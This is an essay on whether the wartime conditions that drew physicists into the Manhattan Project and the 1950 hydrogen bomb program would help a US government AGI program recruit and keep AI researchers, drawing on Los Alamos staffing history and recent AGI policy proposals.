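# Why the Manhattan Project's recruiting conditions do not carry over easily to a state AGI program

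## The proposal for a state AGI program and its comparison with the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American program that designed and built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It began in 1942, cost about $2 billion and produced two types of working weapon within three years. It also quickly drew many of the leading physicists from universities into secret government work at roughly academic pay.

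People who want or expect the US government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, often take the Manhattan Project as their model. They usually have its money, speed or secrecy in mind, but the comparison also implies that the researchers who know how to build AGI would come if the government asked and stay until they had finished. The physicists of the 1940s did come, and most of them stayed, but under wartime conditions that are largely missing in the United States of 2026. Whether AGI researchers would do the same therefore depends largely on which of those conditions led the physicists to join and stay.

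A state AGI program is a government-led effort to build AGI. Governments already buy AI models from companies, test them for dangerous abilities and regulate their use, all of which they can do while the developers remain company employees. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, which is now mostly private. One proposed priority for such a project is to keep checking whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, so it would need staff with enough expertise to judge this.

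### The forecast and the recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state AGI program in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In this account, officials and scientists gradually realize, perhaps after some frightening demonstrations, that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) will decide the military balance. The US government then takes charge. The leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

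Aschenbrenner argued for a state program because he doubted that any private company could keep its models from Chinese spies, and thought it reckless to let a chief executive command something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. He considered literal nationalization possible, but mainly expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government. Under this contractor model, the state would pay for and direct the work while a company employed the researchers, who might never become civil servants.

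Aschenbrenner wrote little about what would bring those researchers in. They would face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a secure facility for handling classified information) and "reduced freedom to leave". They would also give up some of the pleasures of a "ridiculously-overcomped" life. The reasons Aschenbrenner gave for joining were duty, the importance of the work and the company of the same small circle of colleagues. These may be enough for some people, but they are a thin staffing plan. The reduced freedom to leave would also need a legal or contractual basis, which Aschenbrenner did not supply. Aschenbrenner reported that most friends in San Francisco found a government project obvious once they had thought about it, but this does not show that they would join one.

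Even a team of only a few hundred is hard to recruit, because it needs particular people whom frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) want to keep. However, Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research during the project, and wrote in a footnote that lab employees would eventually be "mostly automated". If he is right, the program depends most on willing humans at the start, and has to keep them for a shorter time than a conventional weapons program would.

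The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the idea an official recommendation in November 2024, in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least equal to humans "across all cognitive domains" and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

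The commissioners recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest grade in the system that puts defense orders ahead of a supplier's other business. Both measures would direct money and goods, but neither provides for hiring staff. The commissioners did address hiring in their fourth recommendation, on export controls, where they asked for funds for the Commerce Department to employ more in-house experts and for a fellows program to attract talent. For AGI, they seem to have assumed that the contracted companies would supply the staff.

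The political setting was odd for such a plan when Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February. Both parties wanted to outcompete China, but neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate the AI industry much. A state program would have required far more interference with the companies than the regulation politicians were already declining to pass.

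Calls for public control have since come from the left as well. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argued that the American left should aim to expropriate the AI companies, partly because those companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Adam Thierer had argued against government control that June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing calls for it as a regular feature of technological revolutions. Expropriation would settle who owns the data centers and the models, but the employees could still resign.

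Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI differ, but they share some elements. A critical commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, identifies these as massive public funding, a coordinated top-down structure and a team of the world's brightest minds. Legislators know how to supply the first two, but the argument that a state could assemble such a team has to rely on the history of the 1940s.

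### The position in December 2026

The United States has an AI task force but no state AGI program. President Trump announced the task force as the "AI Force" in September 2026, and by October 4 it had become the Super Intelligence Force. The new name followed an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch.

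Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. Kupor's membership is the only visible sign of interest in staffing, and Trump's announcement did not mention recruiting researchers. Trump had also not said what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

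In Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), Clayton described the purpose as making sure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that American interests come first. The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days after its members adopted their charter on October 15, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for. In *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Gold (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that the members used the same meeting to commission the president's council of science advisers to study risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. A few days later, in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Gold (2026) described the group's focus as using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

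All of this involves supervising private builders. The February report could still recommend something larger, but the known agenda does not suggest that it will. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI initiative with private partners, does not suggest a larger program either. A commentator in the South China Morning Post described it as reducing the government from owner to "mere tenant".

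### Recruiting, retention and the five conditions

Recruiting means getting a person to join a program, and retention means keeping that person for as long as the program needs them. A program can easily succeed at one and fail at the other. A crisis may bring in volunteers who leave within a year because of the salary, the secrecy and the distance from home. A legal penalty for quitting may keep people in the program even though it would never have attracted them.

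In both cases, a person joins when the program looks better overall than their outside option, which is the best job or life they could have by refusing or leaving. They stay for as long as that remains true. Five conditions of the 1940s favored the government in this comparison.

1. Total war, in which a country turns its whole economy and workforce to the fight, left scientists few peacetime research jobs to stay in or go back to.
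2. The draft gave young men a reason to remain in essential work, because quitting could cost them their occupational deferment, the postponement of military service that came with such a job.
3. The scarcity of rival private employers meant that the government seldom had to outbid a company for a nuclear physicist, either at the start or later on.
4. Academic pay norms made a government salary acceptable, since a professor who took one gave up little or nothing.
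5. A clear enemy, Nazi Germany, which might have been building a bomb of its own, gave people a reason to join that had nothing to do with their own careers, and a reason to stay while the danger lasted.

The clear enemy made the work seem more worthwhile, while the other four conditions mostly made the alternatives worse, or at least no better. A government that hopes to repeat the result can try to persuade people that its project is important, but it cannot easily eliminate their other job options.

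The conditions also leaned on one another. Academic pay is enough only while no company is offering many times as much. A deferment is worth having only while there is a draft, and in the 1940s there was a draft because there was a war. (A country can have conscription without total war, as the United States did in the 1950s, which turns out to be convenient for telling the two apart.)

### Which objections to the analogy concern staff

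Critics have attacked the comparison for years, mostly on grounds that have little to do with hiring. Around 2019, Joseph Martin and Marta Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, pointed out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had done the hard science before the project began, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. They added that a bomb is a well-defined technical problem with an unmistakable test of success, and AGI is not. The first objection is weaker now, because companies have since built far more capable systems without a settled theory of intelligence. The second still has some force, because people still disagree about what counts as AGI. But even if both objections were entirely right, they would show only that a program might fail after hiring everyone it wanted.

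Two of their other points concern staff, and the first is the concentration of experts. Physicists fleeing central Europe in the 1930s joined a young and energetic American generation, and the war then let the government direct nearly all the relevant talent to one goal. AI researchers work for competing, profit-seeking companies, and Martin and Halina thought that modern states have "neither the clout nor expectation of compliance" to gather them in the same way, though they allowed that China might be moving in that direction. They wrote that wartime experts could be "conscripted" into the effort. The word overstates the compulsion, at least for the senior physicists, who came by invitation. It also combines the war, the draft and the lack of competing employers, which need separate treatment. The second point is the fear of a Nazi bomb, which the list above includes as the clear enemy.

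Martin and Halina's funding objection is only partly relevant to staffing. They put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion at prices when they were writing, and doubted that any government would spend that much on one technical project in peacetime. Private investors have since supplied money on that scale. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, observed that AI's principal actors, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector, though he was arguing for a larger Energy Department role. This is worse for recruiting than a general shortage of funds, because the government would have to compete for staff with wealthy private employers.

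A more recent critic, the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons, thinks the nuclear comparison has won out over all others in the AI debate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for example, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) identifies three parts of the comparison as understudied: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. On command, Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a lab's chief executive to release a model that others could misuse. The parallel is useful to the extent that it shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But it concerns who should decide, so it affects recruiting only indirectly, through researchers who care who will control what they build. The complaint in Lawfare that AGI will resemble a general-purpose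 technology more than a "wonder weapon" is also only indirectly relevant, because it concerns what a program would gain. It would affect recruiting if researchers came to believe it, since a decisive weapon is a better reason to leave other work than a useful technology is.

Some writers accept the analogy and emphasize people. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, opens with Moe Berg, a baseball player turned intelligence agent, sitting in a Zurich conference room in December 1944 disguised as a physics student. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the bomb are about talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them while America forgets them. This reading is more useful than one that considers only a crash budget, but it doesn't explain why the talent was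 available in the first place.

### Testing one condition at a time

The wartime record alone is not enough to separate the effects of the five conditions, because they all held at once. Other cases can help if one works out how a single condition brought people in or kept them, then looks at a program that lacked it.

One proposed explanation for why physicists joined the Manhattan Project is that total war had largely stopped ordinary academic life. By 1950, when the United States set out to build a hydrogen bomb, universities were back to normal, but Los Alamos still existed and many of the same experts were still working. If the explanation is right, physicists should have turned the hydrogen bomb program down to keep their professorships, and some of those who came should have stayed only for a summer or a year. If they joined as readily as in 1943, total war mattered less than the explanation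 suggests.

A government office trying to hire AI researchers in the 2020s has no war or draft to help it recruit, and it must compete with other employers. If it fails, the vacancies alone cannot show which of these differences is to blame. Better evidence comes from the reasons people gave for refusing or leaving, and from any group that behaved differently from the rest, such as those who joined despite a large pay cut. If an office recruits successfully without one of the Manhattan Project's conditions, that condition may never have mattered, or something else, such as a contract with the researchers' existing employer, may have had the same effect.

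## How wartime conditions staffed the American physics laboratories, 1940 to 1945

The United States had only about 4,000 physicists in 1940, going by the membership of the American Physical Society. Most of the better-known ones had met, because they had trained at the same few universities and went to the same conferences. In a few months, someone with the right reputation could visit most of the people a nuclear laboratory needed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, did so in early 1943, after General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, had picked him to direct the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

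By then most leading physicists had been doing war research for a year or more. Much of it came from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency the engineer Vannevar Bush used to organize American science for the war. *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, traces OSRD's record. By October 1941, OSRD's work involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists.

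That was two months before Pearl Harbor, which counts against any account that attributes the recruiting to total war. The country had a draft and clearly might soon be fighting, but the universities were running more or less normally. OSRD asked less of scientists than Los Alamos did later, though. It wrote contracts with universities and companies, paid their overheads and let the scientists run their own work, so a physicist could often join by changing topic and keeping the same office. The 78 percent is good evidence that a threat short of war can redirect a profession, but much weaker evidence that such a threat can get people to move to Los Alamos.

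### Leave from the universities

When physicists did have to move, their universities treated the move as temporary. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract, and its president, Robert Gordon Sproul, intended from the outset that secret weapons work would end with the war (Pelfrey 2018). Many of the professors at Los Alamos were on leave and had posts to return to, so they could join for the war without having to weigh a career in weapons against one in physics.

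Many also moved with people they knew. University groups at Berkeley, Columbia and Chicago had formed the core of early uranium research, and according to the Nuclear Museum they then provided much of the staff for Los Alamos. Other staff came from Princeton, Minnesota, Purdue and elsewhere.

Staying behind had meanwhile become less attractive, because students were leaving for the services and some of the equipment was going elsewhere. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) records that Los Alamos borrowed a cyclotron and two other particle accelerators during the war and bought them afterwards. A nuclear physicist who turned Oppenheimer down to carry on with ordinary research might have had little equipment to do it with.

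Recruiting was still difficult. According to the article *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Oppenheimer had to recruit for a purpose he could not disclose, at a place he could not name and for a period he could not predict. Groves also wanted the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer had agreed to this, but the people he approached mostly worked for universities under OSRD contracts and did not want to become soldiers. Robert Bacher, a physicist from the wartime radar program, accepted a post on the condition that he would resign as soon as the laboratory became military, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The laboratory stayed civilian. Even during a total war, these physicists could set terms that conscripts could not.

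### How deferment worked

Under the draft law of September 1940, more than 6,000 local boards chose who would serve and granted occupational deferments one man at a time. No employer, including the Army's own bomb project, could get deferments for physicists as a class or for everyone in a laboratory.

Secrecy made these individual requests difficult. Board members sometimes suspected that a young scientist was dodging his duty, and officials had to persuade them otherwise without saying what he did. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly document the draft and the bomb 1942* (2012), describes a request to a Selective Service director in Jefferson City, Missouri. It disclosed that the man was a "cyclotron engineer" at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and that the project was among OSRD's most important. That was a lot to reveal about secret work, but vaguer requests did not succeed.

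Not everyone in Washington accepted that scientists should be deferred from the draft. A British university head warned the Americans that they "cannot turn a fighting man into a chemist", but Time's *Science technical deferment* reported that officials at first seemed to ignore him.

The Army's official personnel history, which covers every part of the project except Los Alamos, shows how draft deferments became harder to get. At first the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, mostly left its contractors to deal with the draft boards. Groves personally supported deferments for only 31 young scientists and technicians. In October 1943 the boards began drafting men who had been fathers since before Pearl Harbor, and in December they stopped deferring men for having dependents. From January 1944 a man under 22 needed a special exception from his state's Selective Service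 director to be deferred.

The District responded by building its own draft office, staffed with people who had worked for Selective Service. By the end of 1946 it had forwarded 61,219 applications and renewals for workers of every kind, so the total is a poor measure of how many physicists the system protected. A more useful figure is the 566 scientists under 22 whom the boards agreed to defer between January and May 1944.

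If a man's deferment failed, he could still return to the same job as a soldier. After the board drafted him, the Army assigned him back to the project, usually in the Special Engineer Detachment. The District's historians counted 209 essential men whom the District's own rules barred it from supporting for deferment, and who returned this way or through the reserves. They found only one needed man whom the project lost. The historians were assessing their own organization, but their finding is believable because drafted men usually returned to the project.

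The rules on quitting mattered more for retention. From December 1944, draft boards could draft "job jumpers", men who left their work without the board's consent, including some whom the boards had earlier found unfit for service. Under civilian labor rules, an employer could also refuse a certificate of availability to a worker it still needed, which in principle kept that worker out of any other job for sixty days.

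The draft put pressure mainly on younger staff, and the average scientific or technical employee at Los Alamos was under 30. Fear of being drafted did not bring in the senior physicists. The District's categories for occupational deferment stopped at 37, and Oppenheimer was 38 when he began recruiting. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was 41.

The laboratory's recruiting difficulties also varied by age. Senior scientists were often keen to come, and it needed few of them. Junior scientists and skilled technicians were much harder to find, partly because security rules forbade recruiting trips to universities, so the laboratory took them from the Army. By the time of Hiroshima, the District had individually selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical men for military assignment to the project. The draft therefore discouraged young civilians from leaving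 and supplied soldiers whom the laboratory did not have to persuade to come.

### Pay and wage controls

Los Alamos usually paid younger scientists on an OSRD scale based on their degrees and how long they had held them. It paid more established scientists on the principle of "no loss, no gain". Professors normally drew their salaries for a ten-month year, so the laboratory paid them twelve-tenths of their old salary for working all twelve months.

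A professor on $4,000, a fairly ordinary salary at the time, would thus have received $4,800 (about $90,000 in 2026 money), a fifth more per year at the same monthly rate of $400. The laboratory made almost no provision for raises above $400 a month. Oppenheimer seems to have drawn about $10,000 a year, or roughly $190,000 today.

The usual claim that physicists moved at their old pay is about right for Los Alamos, at least when pay is compared by the month. It is less accurate for the project's other sites, where the Manhattan District's historians thought that university scientists had probably received the largest raises of any employees. Part of the increase made up for a longer working year and lost lecture fees and royalties, and part of it closed the pay gap with colleagues from industry. But even during the war, physicists knew that they were scarce, and the historians admitted that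 scientists often demanded more than the District thought justified. The District paid because the project could not succeed without them.

Federal wage controls limited how much the laboratories could raise pay to recruit physicists. Under the wartime stabilization rules, contractors needed approval for their pay scales, and salaries above $9,000 (about $170,000 today) needed authorization from the under secretary of war and Groves. Rival employers faced national controls too, so a company could not simply offer a physicist three times as much.

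These controls gave legal support to the academic norm of modest pay, and what happened after they ended suggests how much they had mattered. The atomic laboratories began to complain that they were poaching one another's staff. Complaints about salaries and working conditions led to a committee under Professor Loomis of the University of Illinois, which recommended higher pay in March 1946.

Pay was not a strong attraction. Los Alamos did not get its salary policy approved until February 1944, and it had no system of promotion for its first year. The laboratory had to pay technicians the going rate, so those without degrees often earned more than young physicists. The physicists resented this, with some reason. The laboratory's working population still kept doubling about every nine months.

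### Companies that employed physicists

A good physicist in 1940 could have had a comfortable career in industrial research at Bell Labs, General Electric or Westinghouse. Industrial scientists generally arrived at Los Alamos on higher salaries than professors did.

The war changed physicists' work in industry. Bell Labs worked on radar, and General Electric and Westinghouse built equipment for the plant that separated uranium for the bomb. The Manhattan District's draft office dealt with 344 contractors and subcontractors in 31 states. A physicist who chose a company over a government laboratory in 1943 would probably have worked on a war contract anyway, subject to the same wage controls and the same draft board.

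Edward Condon came to Los Alamos from Westinghouse as one of Oppenheimer's senior administrators and left after about six weeks, largely because he could not stand Groves's security rules. He had an employer to go back to, which made leaving easier. But he was soon working for the bomb project again, as a physicist advising on uranium separation at Berkeley.

Other parts of the government's war effort competed harder for physicists than companies did. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar with OSRD money, had more than 4,000 employees at its peak. That was about the size of the whole American physics profession in 1940, though many of the employees were not physicists. The laboratory could also cite results in the field while the bomb was still theoretical. Companies wanted physicists too, but none could sell a product based on nuclear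 fission in 1943, and this was the Manhattan Project's main advantage.

### The fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. Physicists elsewhere read their results within weeks and could work out that a bomb might be possible. The Nuclear Museum's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) traces the American government's involvement to the fears this raised and to Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt.

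Einstein and Szilard were refugees, as were many of those who pressed hardest for a bomb program in the early years. They had known the German physicists as teachers and colleagues, and they had seen what the Nazi state did to people like them. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that Allied scientists had good reasons to think Germany was ahead. German chemists had discovered fission, and intelligence reports suggested that Germany was interested in heavy water, which is useful for one type of reactor.

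Allied recruits were wrong about Germany's progress. After Germany surrendered, British officers held ten captured German scientists at a country house and secretly recorded them. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the prisoners, who had thought themselves far ahead of the Allies, learned from the news of Hiroshima that they were far behind. The recruits had nevertheless joined because of what they believed about Germany, and secrecy on both sides made that belief difficult to check for years.

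Fear of Germany alone seems to have mattered less to some of the Americans, who also felt that they should be useful. Los Alamos Science (1983) prints a remark made in Berkeley in 1941, apparently by Oppenheimer, that "if I were asked to do a job I could do really well" and it needed doing, he would not refuse. The remark does not mention Germany. It expresses a general sense of duty and a good deal of professional pride, and a war gives people an obvious way to act on such feelings.

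### Rabi, Meitner and Rotblat

Oppenheimer wanted Isidor Rabi, a leading figure in the radar program at MIT, as his second in command, but Rabi declined. He thought radar was more likely to affect the outcome of the war, and he disliked the idea that a weapon of mass destruction should be the culmination of three centuries of physics. He did agree to visit and advise, and Atomic Archive calls him a valuable consultant.

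All five wartime conditions applied to Rabi, although at 44 he was unlikely to be drafted. They were not enough to recruit him because he already had war work that he considered more urgent. A clear enemy gives people a reason to act, but they may still disagree with the government about which project will help. Rabi's moral objection is harder to weigh, since he was willing to assist the laboratory. Perhaps it kept him from making the bomb his main work without making him want the project to fail.

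Lise Meitner's refusal was more complete. An Austrian physicist of Jewish descent, she had fled Berlin in 1938, and within months she and her nephew Otto Frisch had given the first theoretical explanation of fission. In 1943 she had a chance to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos. She was in Stockholm, with poor facilities and little support, and she had as much reason to hate the Nazi government as anyone on the project. She answered that she would have nothing to do with a bomb.

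Meitner refused to join the project, although her existing position was bad, the offer would have put her among the best physicists in the world, and Frisch accepted. If recruits only weighed an offer against their alternatives, she should have been easy to recruit. Her case shows that some people refuse work because of its nature, without making that comparison. There were few such people in the 1940s. A program that needs thousands of people can do without them, but one that depends on particular individuals may not be able to.

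Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British, worked on the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He recalls in *Rotblat Account*, written about forty years later, that it became evident toward the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's departure is an imperfect test of the enemy condition, because the news that Germany was not building a bomb was not his only reason to leave. In March 1944 he had heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. He had also talked at length with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who expected a nuclear arms race after the war. The Nuclear Museum considers these two experiences the main causes of his departure and the German news the final straw, whereas Rotblat gave the German news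 more weight. Either way, he had started to distrust the purpose of the work months before its original justification failed.

Leaving was also unpleasant. When Rotblat gave notice, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. After Rotblat showed that much of the file was invented, the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not hear the argument that had persuaded him to leave, which may be partly why nobody followed.

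### Why most stayed after Germany's surrender

Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, and Los Alamos tested the first bomb ten weeks later, on July 16. The people who had joined to beat Hitler to the bomb kept working on it during those weeks. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, calls it perhaps remarkable that so few of them asked whether they should continue, since they also knew that Japan could not make such a weapon.

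Rotblat had asked colleagues about this, both before he left and long afterwards. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He adds that all of these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

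Rotblat's list is valuable because he knew the people, though having left on principle, he may not be the fairest judge of those who stayed. It also omits the draft. In the spring of 1945, draft boards still wanted men under 30 for the Pacific, and they could take those who quit their jobs. A 25-year-old American physicist who resigned in June had a fair chance of being drafted. Rotblat was 36 and could go home to Britain. Some of the young men who told him they stayed out of curiosity may also have had the draft in mind, or may never have considered leaving because it was so plainly a bad idea.

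Momentum also mattered at Los Alamos, where scientists were racing to assemble the bombs. Richard Feynman, one of the laboratory's youngest group leaders, said ruefully near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Byers contrasts this with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had largely solved its main problems by then, so its scientists had more time to consider the same news about Germany. They held seminars despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck sent the secretary of war a report arguing against an unannounced attack on Japan.

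The comparison between the two laboratories is imperfect, since Chicago also had Szilard, who would probably have dissented anywhere. But it fits what Feynman said about himself. The Chicago critics kept their jobs and expressed their disagreement in a report. They wanted to influence a decision they could not have influenced from outside.

Another reason to stay was the company of other scientists, which few universities could have matched. Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium open to everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training, and anyone who attended regularly could get a fairly complete picture of the whole project. Groves would have preferred each person to know only their own part, but the laboratory's leaders accepted the security risk because they thought scientists worked better with a sense of common effort. Young physicists could hear people like Fermi and Hans Bethe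 discuss unsolved problems. Bohr made several long visits as a consultant, and many of his former students were at Los Alamos.

Groves never meant the project to stop when Germany was defeated. In March 1945 he and the under secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". The war with Japan was still going on, which is probably the simplest reason so many people found it natural to carry on. Showing that curiosity and good colleagues alone kept the staff there would require evidence that they stayed after the fighting ended.

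Senior scientists left Los Alamos in large numbers in the year after Japan surrendered in August 1945. Truslow and Smith write that some staff had already promised to go elsewhere, others had lost interest after the victory, and others did not want to risk staying at a laboratory with no clear future. A water shortage that winter led some of them to leave sooner. The Army was also discharging about 1,600 enlisted men whom the laboratory had to replace.

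Draft boards kept taking men under 26 after the war, and the Manhattan District kept requesting deferments for its young scientists and engineers to keep the team together. The professors had never depended on deferments, and unlike the younger staff they had university posts waiting. Their departure while the draft continued is fair evidence that the draft had not been keeping them there. The timing cannot show whether they left because the war was over or because the bomb was finished, since both happened within a few weeks.

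The new director, Norris Bradbury, had to recruit by more ordinary means. In February 1946 the laboratory introduced a new pay scale to attract people who had earned more elsewhere, and it offered premium wages for work on the Bikini bomb tests, which most scientists disliked. It also stopped paying for departing employees' travel home, to force them to decide whether they were staying. Some of the senior people who left agreed to keep advising the laboratory. That August, 57 consultants attended a conference with staff from all the project's laboratories.

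## Recruiting for the hydrogen bomb in 1950, without total war

In 1950 Los Alamos again tried to recruit leading physicists, this time to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a weapon about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. It would get most of its energy by fusing light atoms. The government had a laboratory, money and, in the Soviet Union, a new enemy. But universities were open and full of students, the country was at peace until the Korean War began in June, and prominent physicists disagreed in public about whether anyone should build the weapon. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how much total war had helped recruiting, though an imperfect one, because physicists began to dispute the purpose of the work around the time the war ended.

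Los Alamos entered 1950 short of theorists. Postwar departures had cut its theoretical division, which did the conceptual design of weapons, from 35 senior scientists to eight in 1946. By the end of 1949 it had 22 full-time theorists, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on the hydrogen bomb program. The shortage was partly due to a lack of housing rather than physicists' unwillingness to work there. In 1948 the director, Norris Bradbury, was reluctant to hire more people because the town had nowhere to house them.

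### The decision and its opponents

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Within weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was pressing for an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The AEC was the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb laboratories from the Army. Strauss wanted it to commit talent and money, if necessary, on a scale comparable to the effort that produced the first atomic bomb.

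*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how quickly this divided the physicists. Edward Teller, who had worked on the Super during the war, was back at Los Alamos on leave from the University of Chicago, according to *Edward Teller*, a government biography from OSTI. In October he visited Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime theoretical division and now taught at Cornell. Oppenheimer heard that Bethe was seriously considering a full-time return. Bethe then had a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if America won, the world that remained would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe decided to stay out.

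At the end of October the AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. All eight members present advised against an all-out effort, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither would develop the weapon. Rabi, who had declined to become Oppenheimer's deputy in 1943, predicted that the government would go ahead anyway and said the only question was who would be willing to join.

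President Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Roosevelt's 1942 decision to build the atomic bomb had been secret, as an essay from Oxford University Press (2013) points out. The people Oppenheimer approached therefore could not discuss the project with outsiders, whereas in 1950 every physicist in the country could form an opinion before a recruiter called. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found that 48 percent of Americans favored the hydrogen bomb and 45 percent opposed it.

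Three days after the announcement, at the end of an American Physical Society meeting in New York, twelve prominent physicists, including Bethe and Weisskopf, issued a statement. They called the hydrogen bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to pledge never to use it first. They did not ask their colleagues to refuse to work on it, so a signer could later join the program without contradicting the statement.

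### Who refused, and why

Teller answered in March with the article "Back to the Laboratories". He wrote that physicists had been "on a honeymoon with mesons", the subatomic particles that then fascinated them, and that the holiday was over. He argued that a scientist's job was to find out how nature works, and that the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build the bomb.

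Bethe had already told Bradbury privately, in mid-February, that developing the weapon was morally wrong and bad for national security, and that he would take no part in any discussion of it. He said he might reconsider if war broke out. Strauss hoped to change Bethe's mind sooner by showing him parts of the confession of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the wartime laboratory who had just admitted spying for the Soviet Union. But the Fuchs case did not move Bethe, who already accepted that the Soviet Union was dangerous. He objected to defending American values by obliterating Russian cities.

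In late March Bradbury went through the other candidates. Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Julian Schwinger of Harvard "won't come as things stand now", though Bradbury thought a word from the university's president, James Conant, might help. Conant had led the opposition on the advisory committee. Bradbury also wanted four theorists from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Oppenheimer was now director, but Oppenheimer was staying neutral.

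In 1943 Oppenheimer had visited physicists himself to persuade them to come to Los Alamos. Bradbury thought that the lack of enthusiasm among men like Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf was spreading to the people they influenced, and Teller complained of the same thing to Congress. It is hard to say how many recruits the program lost as a result. Oppenheimer's enemies later told the FBI that he had talked people out of joining, but he also helped one of the program's main recruits set up a new group.

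Teller toured universities in the late winter and spring and was "shocked at the icyness" of younger colleagues. Many did not want to deal with secrecy, loyalty programs, security clearances, the FBI and politicians, and some also had moral doubts. This account comes from Teller, by way of a congressional aide, but it is fairly believable. He blamed the advisory committee for much of his trouble, so he had no obvious reason to invent complaints about the FBI.

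John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, told the aide he thought good people would stay away as long as security rules kept them from learning how far the project had got. He said many found weapons of mass destruction repugnant and would work on them only if convinced that national defense required it. They would respond to a desperate situation as they had before, but there was no world war in 1950.

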